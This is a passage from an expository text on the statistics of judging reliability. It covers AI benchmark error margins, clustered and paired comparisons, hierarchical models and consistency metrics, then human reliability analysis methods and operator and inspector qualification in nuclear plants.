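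A model that has learned a mistake can also repeat it in every sample, so agreement between samples does not show that an answer is correct. Similarly, four weld-inspection networks trained only on thin plate might all give "clear" a score near 1 when shown a flaw in thick plate.

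## What benchmarks can and cannot show about reliability

Agreement between networks cannot reveal a mistake they share, so someone has to compare their answers with the correct ones. A benchmark does this using the same fixed set of test items for many systems. The result is usually a single percentage, which, like any measurement, has some error.

Suppose a network catches 180 of 200 flawed welds. If the welds are independent, the standard error of the 90% score is

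$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{200}} \approx 0.021,$$

and the 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or about 4 points. The network's detection rate on such welds could easily be 87% or 93%. Halving the margin takes four times as many welds.

The formula fails near 100%, where it gives a perfect score a standard error of zero. By the calculation for failure-free tests, a network that catches all 200 flaws could still have a miss rate of up to 1.5%. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a software library with two kinds of interval that avoid this problem. Very small tests are a problem for any method, and the library in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items.

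### What the margin refers to

The weld network always gives the same answer to the same radiograph, so its score on those 200 welds is exactly 90%, with no margin of error. The 4-point margin applies only to a claim about other welds. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards institute NIST, calls the score on the benchmark's own items benchmark accuracy and performance on all potential similar items generalized accuracy. A reliability claim needs generalized accuracy, which has the wider margin. According to NIST's summary of the publication, *New Report*, two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

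Language models add a second source of error because their answers vary from run to run. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, an early guide from Anthropic, separates the two. If a model answers each of $n$ questions $K$ times, $x$ is its long-run success rate on a question and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single answer's score around that rate, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{score}) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\mathrm{Var}(x) + \frac{E[\sigma^2]}{K}\right).$$

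In Miller's example, success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so $\mathrm{Var}(x) = 1/12$ and $E[\sigma^2] = 1/6$. Asking each question twice cuts the variance of the average score by a third and asking four times cuts it by half, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. For the weld network, $\sigma^2$ is zero, so repeating the test on the same welds does not reduce the variance and only testing more welds does.

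Miller warns against lowering the model's sampling temperature to remove the randomness in its answers. In a true-or-false test, 60% accuracy on a question becomes 100%, and 40% becomes 0%. This moves the noise from the answers to the choice of questions, where repeating each question cannot reduce it. In the same example, $\mathrm{Var}(x)$ triples to 1/4.

### Items that come in groups

Benchmark items are often related. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage may get several questions wrong together. Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error, which adds a term for items in the same group:

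$$SE_{\text{clustered}}^2 = SE^2 + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_c \sum_{i \ne j} (s_{i,c} - \bar{s})(s_{j,c} - \bar{s}),$$

where $s_{i,c}$ is the score on item $i$ of group $c$ and $\bar{s}$ is the average score. If items in a group tend to succeed or fail together, the products are mostly positive and the error grows. For an Anthropic model on DROP it grew by a factor of 3.05, so the 9,622 questions carried about as much information as 1,030 independent ones. On another reading test the factor was only 1.10. (Chandrahas attributes the threefold increase to repeated sampling of the same item, but Miller's figure comes from related questions.)

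Radiographs have the same problem. If the 200 images show 40 welds, with five images of each, and results for the same weld have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the estimate triples and the margin of error grows from 4 to 7 percentage points.

The groups in a benchmark, such as its languages, are also a sample. Sälevä, Ataman and Lignos (2025), in *From tests to effect sizes*, gave four language models the same question-answering test in several languages. Rerunning the models and resampling the questions moved the score within a language by about 1 point. Scores varied far more between languages, with standard deviations of 5 to 12 points. For the model with the largest spread, the standard error of an average over ten languages would be about 0.5 points if the only noise were within languages, and almost 4 points if the languages were treated as a sample from a wider population. The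 smaller figure is enough for someone who cares only about those ten languages, but a supplier who tests a weld network at three plants and sells it to a fourth must also account for the variation between plants.

### Comparing two systems

When two systems take the same test, it is best to compare their results item by item. Suppose network A catches 180 of the 200 flaws and network B catches 172. If the scores are treated as separate measurements, they differ by 4 points with a margin of more than 6, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Now suppose A caught ten flaws that B missed, and B caught two that A missed. Both networks caught or both missed each of the other 188, so those flaws don't help show which network is better. The paired comparison reduces the margin to 3.4 points. If the networks were equally good, the probability of a split at least this uneven among the 12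 disagreements would be 0.04, according to an exact test.

Miller also gives a formula for how many items a comparison needs. To detect a 3-percentage-point difference 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, a typical language-model test needs about 970 independent questions. For two weld networks that disagree on 6% of flaws, detecting a 1-point difference would require about 4,700 flawed welds.

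Leaderboards compare many systems at once, which makes it more likely that some difference between them will look significant by chance. In July 2026 Chandrahas reanalysed the published scores of nine models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 14,042 questions. After correction for the 36 pairwise comparisons among the models, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not statistically significant.

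The result is weaker than it sounds. The models date from 2024 or earlier. Only their total scores were public, so Chandrahas could not compare their answers question by question and calls the count an upper bound. Each of the three gaps is between 2.1 and 2.4 standard errors wide and would be significant at the 5% level if tested alone. If the models' answers had a correlation of 0.5, all three would be significant even after the correction. The reanalysis supports the case for publishing item-level results more strongly than the claim that a third of rankings are noise.

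### Pooling information between groups

A plant that tests a network on several kinds of weld could estimate each detection rate separately, but a kind with ten welds would have a huge margin. It could also combine all the welds into one rate and lose the differences. A hierarchical Bayesian model is a compromise. It treats the rates as draws from a common distribution, which it estimates along with the rates themselves:

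$$k_j \sim \mathrm{Binomial}(n_j, p_j), \qquad \log\frac{p_j}{1-p_j} \sim \mathrm{Normal}(\mu, \sigma).$$

Here $k_j$ is the number of flaws caught among $n_j$ welds of kind $j$, $\mu$ is the typical rate on a log-odds scale and $\sigma$ is how much the kinds differ. The model uses partial pooling, which pulls each estimate towards the typical rate, most strongly where data are few. The posterior gives a distribution for every $p_j$, so the assessor can calculate the probability that the network meets its limit on thick plate. It also gives distributions for $\mu$ and $\sigma$, which she can use to predict the rate for an untested kind if she believes it resembles the others.

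A simplified example with a beta prior shows how much partial pooling can change an estimate. Suppose results from other kinds of weld suggest a detection rate of 90%, and this prior estimate is given the weight of 20 flaws. The network then detects 6 of 10 flaws in a new alloy. The raw rate is 60%, but the pooled estimate is $(18+6)/(20+10) = 80\%$. If the network had detected 600 of 1,000 flaws, the pooled estimate would be 60.6%. Hierarchical models therefore differ from simple error bars mainly when a group is small, and their estimates then depend on the assumption that the groups are alike. An assessor who has a physical reason to think flaws are harder to detect in the new alloy should not pool it with easy welds.

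*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a framework from the UK's AI Security Institute, applies such a model to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results on 1,257 coding items and 6,768 reasoning items. The posterior means are 47% for coding (95% interval 44% to 49%) and 84% for reasoning (83% to 85%). The paper reports that ordinary standard errors are much narrower and may mislead, but it compares a single standard error with a 95% interval. Multiplying the ordinary errors by 1.96 gives intervals of 44% to 50% for coding and 83% to 85% for reasoning, which are practically the same as the model's, because pooling had almost no effect with thousands of items.

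The overall score does change, because the two methods weight the domains differently. Averaging all the items gives about 78%, since most of them are reasoning questions, while the hierarchical model puts the overall rate midway between the two domains, near 65%. Neither weighting is right for a reliability claim, which should take its weights from the operating profile.

The estimates also depend on the prior. Luettgau and colleagues' prior for $\sigma$ puts the expected difference between domains at roughly 0.1 in log-odds, but coding and reasoning differ by about 1.8. Thousands of items were enough to outweigh the prior, but with only ten per domain, the model's estimates for coding and reasoning would have been close together.

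Their rule for comparing models also needs care. They call two models equivalent if one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's. By that rule, a network that caught 9 of 10 flaws would be equivalent to one that caught 9,000 of 10,000, although the first might have a true detection rate of 60%.

Keller and colleagues applied a related class of statistical models to 22 language models and three benchmarks. Their estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to plain averages and had narrower intervals, but required more assumptions about the data. The method also estimates how difficult each question is. On a set of graduate-level science questions, those estimates bore little relation to the difficulty ratings assigned by the question writers. If inspectors sort a weld archive into "easy" and "hard" cases, their labels may be equally poor predictors of which cases a network gets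 wrong.

Sometimes a benchmark's groups of related prompts are not labelled. In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026) group prompts by similarity of meaning, treat the number of groups as unknown, and assume that all prompts in a group have the same success rate. They then average across groups, giving each group equal weight. On four sets of attack prompts, they found that treating every prompt as independent overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6.

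On one of these sets, simple averages gave two small models success rates of 31% and 21%. The grouped model gave 26% and 24%, and a version with groups labelled by people gave 20% and 23%, which reverses the order. Under the grouped model, the first small model's interval narrowed from 22–40% to 24–28%, which is unusual for a correction of this kind. It narrowed because the new interval covers uncertainty about the groups in the benchmark but not about which groups were included. In NIST's terms it is closer to benchmark accuracy, so it is too narrow for a claim about attacks in general.

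### Average success and consistency

Language models can have the same average score on two sets of tasks but fail in different ways on each. In an example from NIST's summary, models scored about 83% both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether arguments are valid. They tended to get the same table questions right or wrong every time, but were more likely to answer the same argument question correctly in one run and incorrectly in the next.

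Suppose an agent, a language model that carries out tasks with software tools, succeeds in 90% of runs, and someone runs one randomly chosen task eight times. If every task has the same 10% risk of failure on each run, the chance of eight successes is $0.9^8 \approx 0.43$. If one task in ten always fails and the others never do, the chance is 0.90. For eight different tasks picked at random, it is 0.43 in both cases. The second kind of failure is easier to manage, because people can take over the tasks that always fail once they have been identified.

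A common metric for language models, pass@k, measures the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. With the same 10% risk of failure on every task, pass@8 is 0.99999999. This is useful if a reliable checker can pick out the successful attempt, but very misleading if the agent gets only one. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) recommends a posterior mean and interval instead, and finds that they give more stable rankings of models on mathematics contests. A mean success rate would still be the same for both agents, though, because it is an average.

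Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose twelve metrics to cover what averages leave out.

| Dimension | What the metrics measure |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same mix and order of actions, and cost about the same |
| Robustness | How much accuracy survives tool failures, changed data formats and reworded instructions |
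| Predictability | Calibration, AUROC and Brier score of the agent's stated confidence |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks set rules, and how serious the breaches are |

Their measure of outcome consistency takes the fraction $\hat{p}_t$ of successful runs on each of $T$ tasks and averages:

$$C_{\text{out}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t (2\hat{p}_t - 1)^2.$$

An agent that always fails the same tasks scores 1, and one with a 10% risk of failure on every task scores 0.64 in the long run. With few runs, scores are too high on average. At five runs per task, as in the Princeton study, the second agent would average 0.71, and an agent that succeeds at random half the time would average 0.2 instead of the long-run 0.

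Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that reliability had improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, while accuracy rose steadily. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by the same team, adds that agents often handled tool failures well but did poorly when instructions were reworded, and that most could not predict which tasks they would get wrong. Its figures cover models released from early 2024 to late 2025, so they may not describe the much stronger models of late 2026.

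The team's predictability score is 1 minus the Brier score, so it also rewards accuracy, although the team describes its metrics as independent of accuracy. An agent that is right 50% of the time and always states 50% confidence scores 0.75, while one that is right 90% of the time and always states 90% confidence scores 0.91. Rising accuracy alone should therefore have lifted the overall reliability score a little, which makes the small gains in reliability more striking.

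Rabanser and colleagues sensibly keep safety out of their overall score. They calculate safety by multiplying the frequency of breaches by their average severity and subtracting the result from 1, so an agent that commits a catastrophic breach in 1% of tasks gets the same 0.99 as one that commits a minor breach in 4%.

### Errors that more items do not cure

The margins of error discussed so far shrink as a test grows, but some errors do not. Suppose a system's real success rate is 80%, but it saw a fifth of the test items in training and gets all of those right. It will score about 84%. A test with ten times as many items and the same share seen in training would give the same 84%, with a smaller margin of error.

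Faulty grading has a similar effect. If the graders reject one correct answer in ten, a perfect system scores 90%. A score well above that would be a reason to suspect leaks, because the system would need information about which correct answers the graders accept.

SWE-bench Verified asks a model to fix problems in real software and runs tests on the result. It was a standard measure of coding ability for a time, but Epoch AI (September 2026), in *SWE-bench Verified*, reports that OpenAI declared in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

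Grading errors especially distort measures of confidence. Suppose an agent is right on every task and states 99% confidence, but the answer key is wrong for 5% of the tasks. Its measured accuracy is 95%, so it appears overconfident by 4 points when it was underconfident by 1. The Princeton team encountered this problem in τ-bench, a simulated customer-service test. When they removed tasks with known grading errors, predictability scores improved for almost every agent.

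The usual defence against leaks is to keep the test data secret. In 2026 NIST started a programme that tests models on data their developers cannot see. It begins with image analysis (Bordoloi, 2026, *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment*). Keeping the data secret does not prevent grading errors, and it may delay their discovery because fewer people can check the answers.

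A benchmark can also be clean and correctly graded but test the wrong thing. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity* lists "construct underrepresentation" among the threats to AI evaluation, meaning that the items cover only part of the ability the score is supposed to measure. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Nuclear Evaluation (GAINE)* (Boring, Spielman and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Idaho National Laboratory for language models in nuclear plants, distinguishes benchmarking from validation. Benchmarking compares a system with its rivals or its earlier versions, while validation tests whether it works for its users on their actual tasks. A weld network could outperform every rival on a public set of radiographs and still be unfit for a plant whose films come from a different scanner.

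### Credit for not answering

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for anything else, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Suppose two models can each correctly answer 70% of the questions on a test with four options per question. The model that leaves the rest blank scores 70%, while the one that guesses at random scores 77.5% on average, even though it gives wrong answers to 22.5% of the questions.

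Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit but may still rate "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a false statement. They argue that training models to do well on such tests teaches them to bluff.

Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold $t$ in the instructions and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. A model whose answer has a chance $c$ of being right then expects

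$$c - (1-c)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

points, which is positive only if $c > t$. At a threshold of 75% the penalty is 3 points. (The paper gives 2, which corresponds to a threshold of two thirds.) With the 3-point penalty, the model that leaves blanks still scores 70% and the one that guesses drops to 10%.

Since then, researchers have built more tests that reward models for stating their confidence accurately. ConfidenceBench ranks models by Brier score, and Rabanser and colleagues include the same score in their measure of reliability. But Kalai and colleagues had argued that adding such tests would not be enough while the main leaderboards still rewarded guessing. OpenAI stopped using a version of SWE-bench, one of the ten benchmarks, because of leaks and faulty tests, not because of how it treated abstention.

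### A benchmark for the weld system

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, hold that a reliability claim is valid only with a definition of failure, a specified range of operating conditions and documented evidence. For the weld network and its limit of 1 miss in 1,000, a benchmark that could support the claim would need the following:

1. **Failure.** A miss is a weld that the network marks "clear" although it has a flaw that needs action. Pan and colleagues count a justified referral to a person as a success. The plant should report the share of flawed welds referred as a separate figure, because inspectors will miss some of them.
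2. **Conditions.** The specification lists the alloys, thicknesses, flaw types, films and scanners, with the share of each in the plant's work. The testers publish a miss rate and a count for every kind of weld, and use the plant's shares to combine them.
3. **Flawed welds.** The test needs about 3,000 without a miss, counted as welds and not as images. If many come from one batch or one workshop, it needs more.
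4. **Sound welds.** With 1,000 of them, a false-alarm rate of 5% has a margin of about 1.4 points.
5. **The truth.** Testers establish it by a method other than reading the same radiograph, such as ultrasound or cutting the weld open. They also apply that method to a random sample of welds that inspectors had passed, to find the flaws that people overlook.
6. **Repeats.** The network's answer to one image never varies, so testers radiograph some flawed welds five times, with fresh positioning and exposure, and report how many flaws the network catches every time.
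7. **Custody.** Somebody other than the developer keeps the images and records every attempt. If a developer submitted ten unrelated networks, all exactly at the limit, the chance that at least one would pass is about 40%.
8. **Expiry.** The result applies to one version of the network, with one decision threshold and one way of preparing images. Pan and colleagues require developers to document every change and retest the affected parts.

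A plant that cannot afford all this should reduce the number of welds before it gives up custody or the independent check. If the system caught every flaw in 300 flawed welds, the test would still support an upper limit of 1 in 100 on its miss rate. A test on 3,000 welds from the developer's training data would not support that limit.

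## How the reliability of human operators is assessed

Nuclear plants accept human inspectors on the basis of human reliability analysis, licensing and qualification, and do not require them to find 3,000 flaws without a miss before starting work. Human reliability analysis estimates how likely a person is to fail at a particular task under particular conditions, regardless of who performs it. Licensing and qualification assess the individual, usually without producing a probability of failure.

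### From a task to a probability

Human reliability analysis normally begins with the plant's probabilistic risk assessment, its model of how accidents could develop. Suppose a cooling pump stops, its automatic backup fails to start, and the operators have 30 minutes to start a spare pump by hand. The analyst defines their failure to start it as an event in the model. She breaks the task into steps: noticing the alarm, working out which pump has stopped, finding the right procedure and turning the right switch. She talks to operators and walks through the task in the control room to learn how long it takes, what the displays show and how often crews practise it. She uses these conditions, called performance-shaping factors, to assign a human error probability (HEP), the chance that a crew fails at this task in this context.

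The last step is to put the HEP into the risk model. If the pump stops once in 100 years and the backup fails on 1 occasion in 1,000, the operators face this task about once in 100,000 years. The spare pump would then fail to start when needed about once every 10 million years with an HEP of 0.01, or once every 200,000 years with an HEP of 0.5.

Most methods start with a standard value for the type of task and modify it by factors for the context, according to *Challenges in Applying Human Reliability Analysis in Systems Containing Artificial Intelligence* (Skogstad, Boring and Hayes, 2024). The methods differ in their tables and in how they combine the factors.

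### THERP and its tables

The Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP) is arguably the oldest of these methods. Alan Swain developed it in the 1960s at Sandia, a US weapons laboratory, where the concern was errors by people assembling nuclear weapons. Swain and Guttmann (1980) published the nuclear power version in draft as *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, and the final version followed in 1983. Skogstad and colleagues note that analysts still use its error estimates in many industries, and with technology that control rooms did not have in 1983.

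THERP has ten steps. The analyst describes the system, the situation, the staff and their tasks, identifies where errors are likely, and estimates the chance of each error and the chance that nobody catches it. After working out the consequences, the analyst proposes changes to the plant and repeats the steps. To calculate the probabilities, the analyst draws a tree in which each action splits into a success branch and a failure branch, then multiplies the probabilities along each path.

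The handbook supplies the probabilities. These are some of the draft's values for a person who checks someone else's work, with uncertainty bounds in brackets:

| Kind of check | Chance of overlooking an error |
|---|---|
| Routine, with a checklist or written procedure | 0.10 (0.05 to 0.5) |
| Routine, without written material | 0.20 (0.10 to 0.9) |
| Special one-off check, such as a supervisor watching a novice | 0.05 (0.01 to 0.10) |

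If an operator makes an error 3 times in 1,000 and a colleague checking the work against a written procedure misses 1 error in 10, the chance of an uncaught error is $0.003 \times 0.10 = 0.0003$. A second checker only halves that chance, because people who expect to find nothing wrong tend to overlook the same errors. For routine tasks, a third checker doesn't lower the handbook's estimate any further.

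Swain and Guttmann had no objective data on checkers in nuclear plants, so they estimated these values by extrapolating from studies of factory inspectors and from their own experience in weapons production. An earlier reactor study had used 0.10 for checking, and they found no reason to change it. They halved it for special checks, when people are more alert, and doubled it for checks without written material. They considered the handbook's probabilities good enough to compare different arrangements of equipment and procedures, and to make rough comparisons between plants.

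The factory studies resemble weld inspection more than control-room work. Inspectors found between 30% and 90% of the defects. They did worst when 1% or fewer of the items were defective, when the work was passive, and when they had to look for several types of defect at once. A radiographer reading films of mostly sound welds, any of which might contain pores, cracks or lack of fusion, works under all three conditions.

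### Medians and error factors

An analyst who writes "0.003, error factor 3" means that her best estimate is 0.003 and that the true value probably lies within a factor of 3 either way, between 0.001 and 0.009. The usual convention is a lognormal distribution, a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with 0.003 as its median. The bounds are the 5th and 95th percentiles, and the error factor is

$$EF = \sqrt{\frac{\text{upper bound}}{\text{lower bound}}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.009}{0.001}} = 3.$$

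A risk model multiplies and adds expected frequencies, so it needs the mean. The mean of a lognormal distribution is its median multiplied by $e^{\sigma^2/2}$, where $\sigma = \ln(EF)/1.645$. For an error factor of 3 and a median of 0.003, the mean is 0.0037, a small difference. For an error factor of 10, the mean is 2.7 times the median, and an analyst who enters the median by mistake will understate the risk by that factor.

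The bounds in THERP combine two things in one interval: variation between people and situations (aleatory uncertainty, in the terms used for systems A and B) and the analysts' doubt about the estimate itself (epistemic uncertainty). An analyst can't tell from the interval whether crews differ in reliability or are all alike with an unknown error rate.

### A diagnosis in SPAR-H

Idaho National Laboratory developed SPAR-H, a simpler method, for the NRC's own risk analysts. Its manual, NUREG/CR-6883 (Gertman and colleagues, 2005), has only two base rates, 0.01 for diagnosis and 0.001 for action. The analyst rates eight factors and multiplies the base rate by the matching numbers. For diagnosis while the reactor is at power, the multipliers are:

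| Factor | Better than normal | Worse than normal |
|---|---|---|
| Available time | 0.1 or 0.01 | 10, or certain failure |
| Stress | none | 2 or 5 |
| Complexity | 0.1 | 2 or 5 |
| Experience and training | 0.5 | 10 |
| Procedures | 0.5 | 5, 20 or 50 |
| Displays and controls | 0.5 | 10 or 50 |
| Fitness for duty | none | 5, or certain failure |
| Work processes | 0.8 | 2 |

Suppose the crew with the failed pump is under high stress (2), faces a highly complex situation (5) and has little experience (10), while everything else is normal. The product is 100, and $0.01 \times 100 = 1$, which would make failure certain. With three or more unfavourable factors, the manual therefore requires a correction:

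$$\mathrm{HEP} = \frac{0.01 \times 100}{0.01 \times (100 - 1) + 1} = \frac{1}{1.99} \approx 0.50.$$

The correction amounts to multiplying the odds of failure instead of the probability, so the result can never exceed 1. The crew also has to carry out the action. Under the same conditions, the probability of failure in this step is about 0.03, because low experience has a multiplier of only 3 for actions. The total probability of failure is about 0.53.

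Because the correction starts only at the third unfavourable factor, adding that factor can lower the estimated HEP. Poor displays (10) and low experience (10) together give an HEP of 1, but adding high stress triggers the correction and lowers the estimate to 0.67. In this case, an analyst would do better to apply the correction throughout, which gives 0.50 without the stress and 0.67 with it.

SPAR-H also represents uncertainty differently from THERP, using the HEP as the mean of a beta distribution whose first parameter is about ½, as in the Jeffreys prior. For an HEP of 0.01, the 5th and 95th percentiles are roughly 0.00004 and 0.04, a thousandfold range. This shows more clearly how little the analyst knows, but such a wide range also rules out very little.

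### IDHEAS, the US regulator's own method

NRC staff have since developed a method that draws more on psychology. *The General Methodology of An Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS-G)* (Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, 2021) divides the mental work of a task into detection, understanding, decision-making, action and coordination between teams. A crew can fail at any of the five. *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* (Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, 2022) is the version for everyday use.

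IDHEAS-ECA separates running out of time from getting something wrong. If $P_t$ is the probability that the crew needs longer than it has, and $P_c$ is the probability that it errs even with enough time, then

$$\mathrm{HEP} = 1 - (1 - P_t)(1 - P_c).$$

Suppose the time crews take to start the spare pump is normally distributed, with a mean of 20 minutes and a standard deviation of 5 minutes. They have 30 minutes, so the probability that they run out of time, $P_t$, is 0.023. If the probability that they fail even with enough time, $P_c$, is 0.01, the human error probability (HEP) is about 0.033, and most of it comes from crews running out of time. Better displays would help mainly by saving time, which would be hard to see from SPAR-H's single multiplier for time.

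To find $P_c$, the analyst considers 20 factors. Three of them (how familiar the scenario is, how good the information is and how complex the task is) set a base probability for each kind of failure. The others have weights $w_i$ that modify it, and the method adds their effects instead of multiplying them:

$$P = P_{\text{base}} \times \Bigl(1 + \sum_i (w_i - 1)\Bigr).$$

Weights of 2, 5 and 10 would raise the base probability by a factor of 15 under this rule, compared with 100 under simple multiplication. The choice of rule can therefore matter more than any of the weights. Which rule is right depends on how people behave, and finding out would require observing crews under stress, crews with little experience and crews with both.

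### Where the numbers come from

Much of the evidence is older than the methods that use it. The SPAR-H manual did not explain where its multipliers came from, so Boring and Blackman, who worked on the method, wrote a paper on their origin. They traced many of the values to THERP and other earlier sources, and found that the developers had filled the gaps by expert judgement. Two methods may therefore agree because they rely on the same old estimate.

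In the 1980s the NRC tested two ways to make expert judgement of HEPs and their uncertainty bounds more systematic. In the first, experts estimate each probability directly. In the second, they compare many pairs of tasks and say which task in each pair people are more likely to get wrong. The analyst ranks the tasks from these answers, then converts the ranking into probabilities using a few tasks whose error rates are already known. People find comparisons easier than direct estimates, but all the resulting probabilities depend on those few known error rates.

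Reports of real events are valuable because they describe errors people made in actual work. But they seldom record how many times people did the same job correctly, so they usually aren't enough to calculate an error rate. They also over-represent errors with visible consequences.

Simulator records show how many crews attempted each task and how many made errors. The Electric Power Research Institute, a US industry body, collected more than 1,000 data points at six plants in the 1980s, covering 117 different tasks. The results confirmed that a crew's chance of responding depends strongly on the time available, but not that it depends on the other factors the researchers had expected to matter. With about nine observations per task, the study could hardly have detected a moderate effect or measured a small error rate. Newer collections include SACADA in the United States and HuREX in South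 Korea, which record operators' performance in simulators in much more detail. The NRC has also gathered published data for IDHEAS.

In *A Dynamic and High-Precision Method for Scenario-Based HRA Synthetic Data Collection*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025) criticise most methods for still relying on expert estimates, and note that an error with a probability of 0.001 may take 1,000 observations to appear once. They trained a language model on simulator sessions with real reactor operators to predict how heavy the operators would find their workload. This could produce a lot of data cheaply, but the data are predicted workload scores, and researchers would still have to show how workload relates to errors.

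Bayesian updating can combine a handbook value with new counts. A beta distribution with about the same mean and spread as "0.003, error factor 3" has parameters of roughly 1.8 and 470. If crews then make 2 errors in 100 simulator trials, the mean rises from 0.0037 to

$$\frac{1.8 + 2}{1.8 + 470 + 100} \approx 0.0066.$$

The estimate barely doubles from the handbook value, even though the observed rate was 0.02, because an error factor of 3 gives the handbook value the weight of about 470 observations. That is a lot of weight for a value that someone originally extrapolated from a factory. Wider error factors would give the simulator data more weight.

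### Predictions compared with real crews

For decades hardly anyone checked HRA predictions against people doing the tasks. The International HRA Empirical Study made this comparison at the Halden reactor project in Norway, and the NRC published the study's overall conclusions in 2014. Thirteen teams of analysts, most of them using different methods, predicted how licensed crews would perform in a simulator. The teams received descriptions of the scenarios, procedures and crews, and the organisers withheld the results until the analysts had submitted their predictions.

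In one scenario, a tube bursts in a steam generator, and the crew has to identify and isolate the damaged generator within a time limit. In the basic version, 1 of 14 crews missed the limit. In the complex version, a steam line also broke, and the crews did not get the radiation readings that normally point to a burst tube. Seven of the 14 crews missed the limit. The procedures were much the same in both versions, so an analyst who considered only the procedural steps would not have seen the difference.

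The teams' estimates for the same event often differed by a factor of ten or more, and several teams were too optimistic about the hardest events. No method was consistently best. Methods that made analysts consider why a crew might misunderstand the situation tended to produce better explanations of what went wrong, but this did not guarantee accurate estimates.

Nearly every team in the Norwegian study used its own method, so it was unclear whether the methods or the analysts had caused the spread in results. To address this, a follow-up study at a US plant's simulator had nine teams use four methods, with at least two teams per method. Teams using the same method still produced human error probabilities (HEPs) that differed, in some cases by a factor of ten or more. They had made different assumptions about what the crew would find difficult and had rated the same conditions differently.

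A small disagreement can produce such a gap. Two SPAR-H analysts agree that the crew with the failed pump is under high stress. One rates the situation moderately complex and the crew's experience normal, and gets an error probability of 0.04 for the diagnosis. The other rates the situation highly complex and the experience low, and gets 0.50.

These studies test how tasks rank by difficulty better than they test the size of the probabilities. If all 14 crews complete a task, its HEP could still be as high as 19%, the upper limit at 95% confidence. Only four crews took part in the US study, and four successes out of four are compatible with an HEP of over 50%. The studies can therefore show that a method underestimates the difficulty of a hard task, but they can't confirm that an HEP of 0.001 is right. Most tasks in a plant's risk model have HEPs far too low to measure with 14 crews.

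### Does a simulator predict a real event?

Crews in a simulator know that something is about to go wrong, so they should notice it sooner than a crew on an uneventful night shift. They also know that nobody will be hurt, which removes the fear that might make real operators perform worse. Both effects would make crews look more reliable in a simulator than they are in a real plant. However, researchers choose difficult scenarios in order to see some failures, and at Halden the crews worked at computer screens instead of their own plant's control boards, which may have slowed them down.

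Evidence about how people perform under real fear is scarce and old. THERP based its estimates for extreme stress on a study of in-flight emergencies and on US Army experiments in which soldiers believed they were in danger. Swain and Guttmann used these to derive a human error probability (HEP) of about 0.25 for tasks that require thought during a severe accident. No ethics committee would approve the army experiments today, so similar experiments are unlikely to provide better data.

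Simulator sessions can only show how operators handle the events the simulator reproduces. The presidential commission on the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island found that the simulator used to train its operators had not been programmed to reproduce the conditions they met. Their performance in it could not have revealed that they would misread those conditions. More sessions in the same simulator would not have solved this problem, which is the same as that of an archive without thick plate.

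Simulator studies are most convincing on how crews make errors and which conditions make a task harder, because the simulator's artificial elements are present in all the conditions being compared. Absolute error rates need to be adjusted for the difference between simulator and plant. Nobody has a reliable figure for that adjustment, because real accidents are too rare and too different from one another to provide it.

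### Licensing the operator

An HEP applies to any qualified crew, so the crew's qualifications have to be established separately. In the United States, the NRC licenses each reactor operator individually. Candidates must score at least 80% in a written examination and pass an operating test, partly in a simulator, where examiners watch how they handle faults. A licence lasts six years. During that time, operators take an operating test every year and a written examination at least every two years, and those who fail must retrain before returning to duty. In Britain, the operating company has more of the responsibility. ONR licenses the site and requires the company, as a licence condition, to appoint suitably qualified and experienced people to control anything that may affect safety.

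None of these tests estimates a failure probability. The written examination for a US reactor operator has 75 questions, so a score of 80% has a margin of error of 9 points either way, by the usual formula for benchmarks. A candidate who would get 75% of all possible questions right has about a one in five chance of passing. Regulators accept this uncertainty because the examination is only part of the evidence. The candidate has also completed months of training, works beside colleagues, and will take another test within a year or two.

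### Qualifying the weld inspector

Weld inspectors take a practical test that is much more like a benchmark. Under the international standard ISO 9712, candidates take theory exams and then inspect specimens with known flaws. The certificate lasts five years, and inspectors also need a yearly test of their near vision. For ultrasonic inspection of reactor components, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' code also requires blind trials on realistic specimens, some with flaws and some without, so that a candidate who reports flaws everywhere will fail.

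Short tests mainly weed out the worst candidates. If passing requires finding at least 8 of 10 flaws, a candidate who finds 90% of flaws in the long run will pass 93% of the time, but one who finds only 70% will still pass 38% of the time.

To support the industry's target of 90% detection with 95% confidence, an inspector has to find all 29 flaws in a test of 29. An inspector who finds only 90% of flaws in the long run has less than a 5% chance of doing so. The same formula applies to a network tested without a miss.

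An inspector who finds 95% of flaws, comfortably above the target, has only a 23% chance of finding all 29, as the rule requires. A longer test that allows one miss in 46 flaws supports the same claim and raises that inspector's chance of passing to about 32%.

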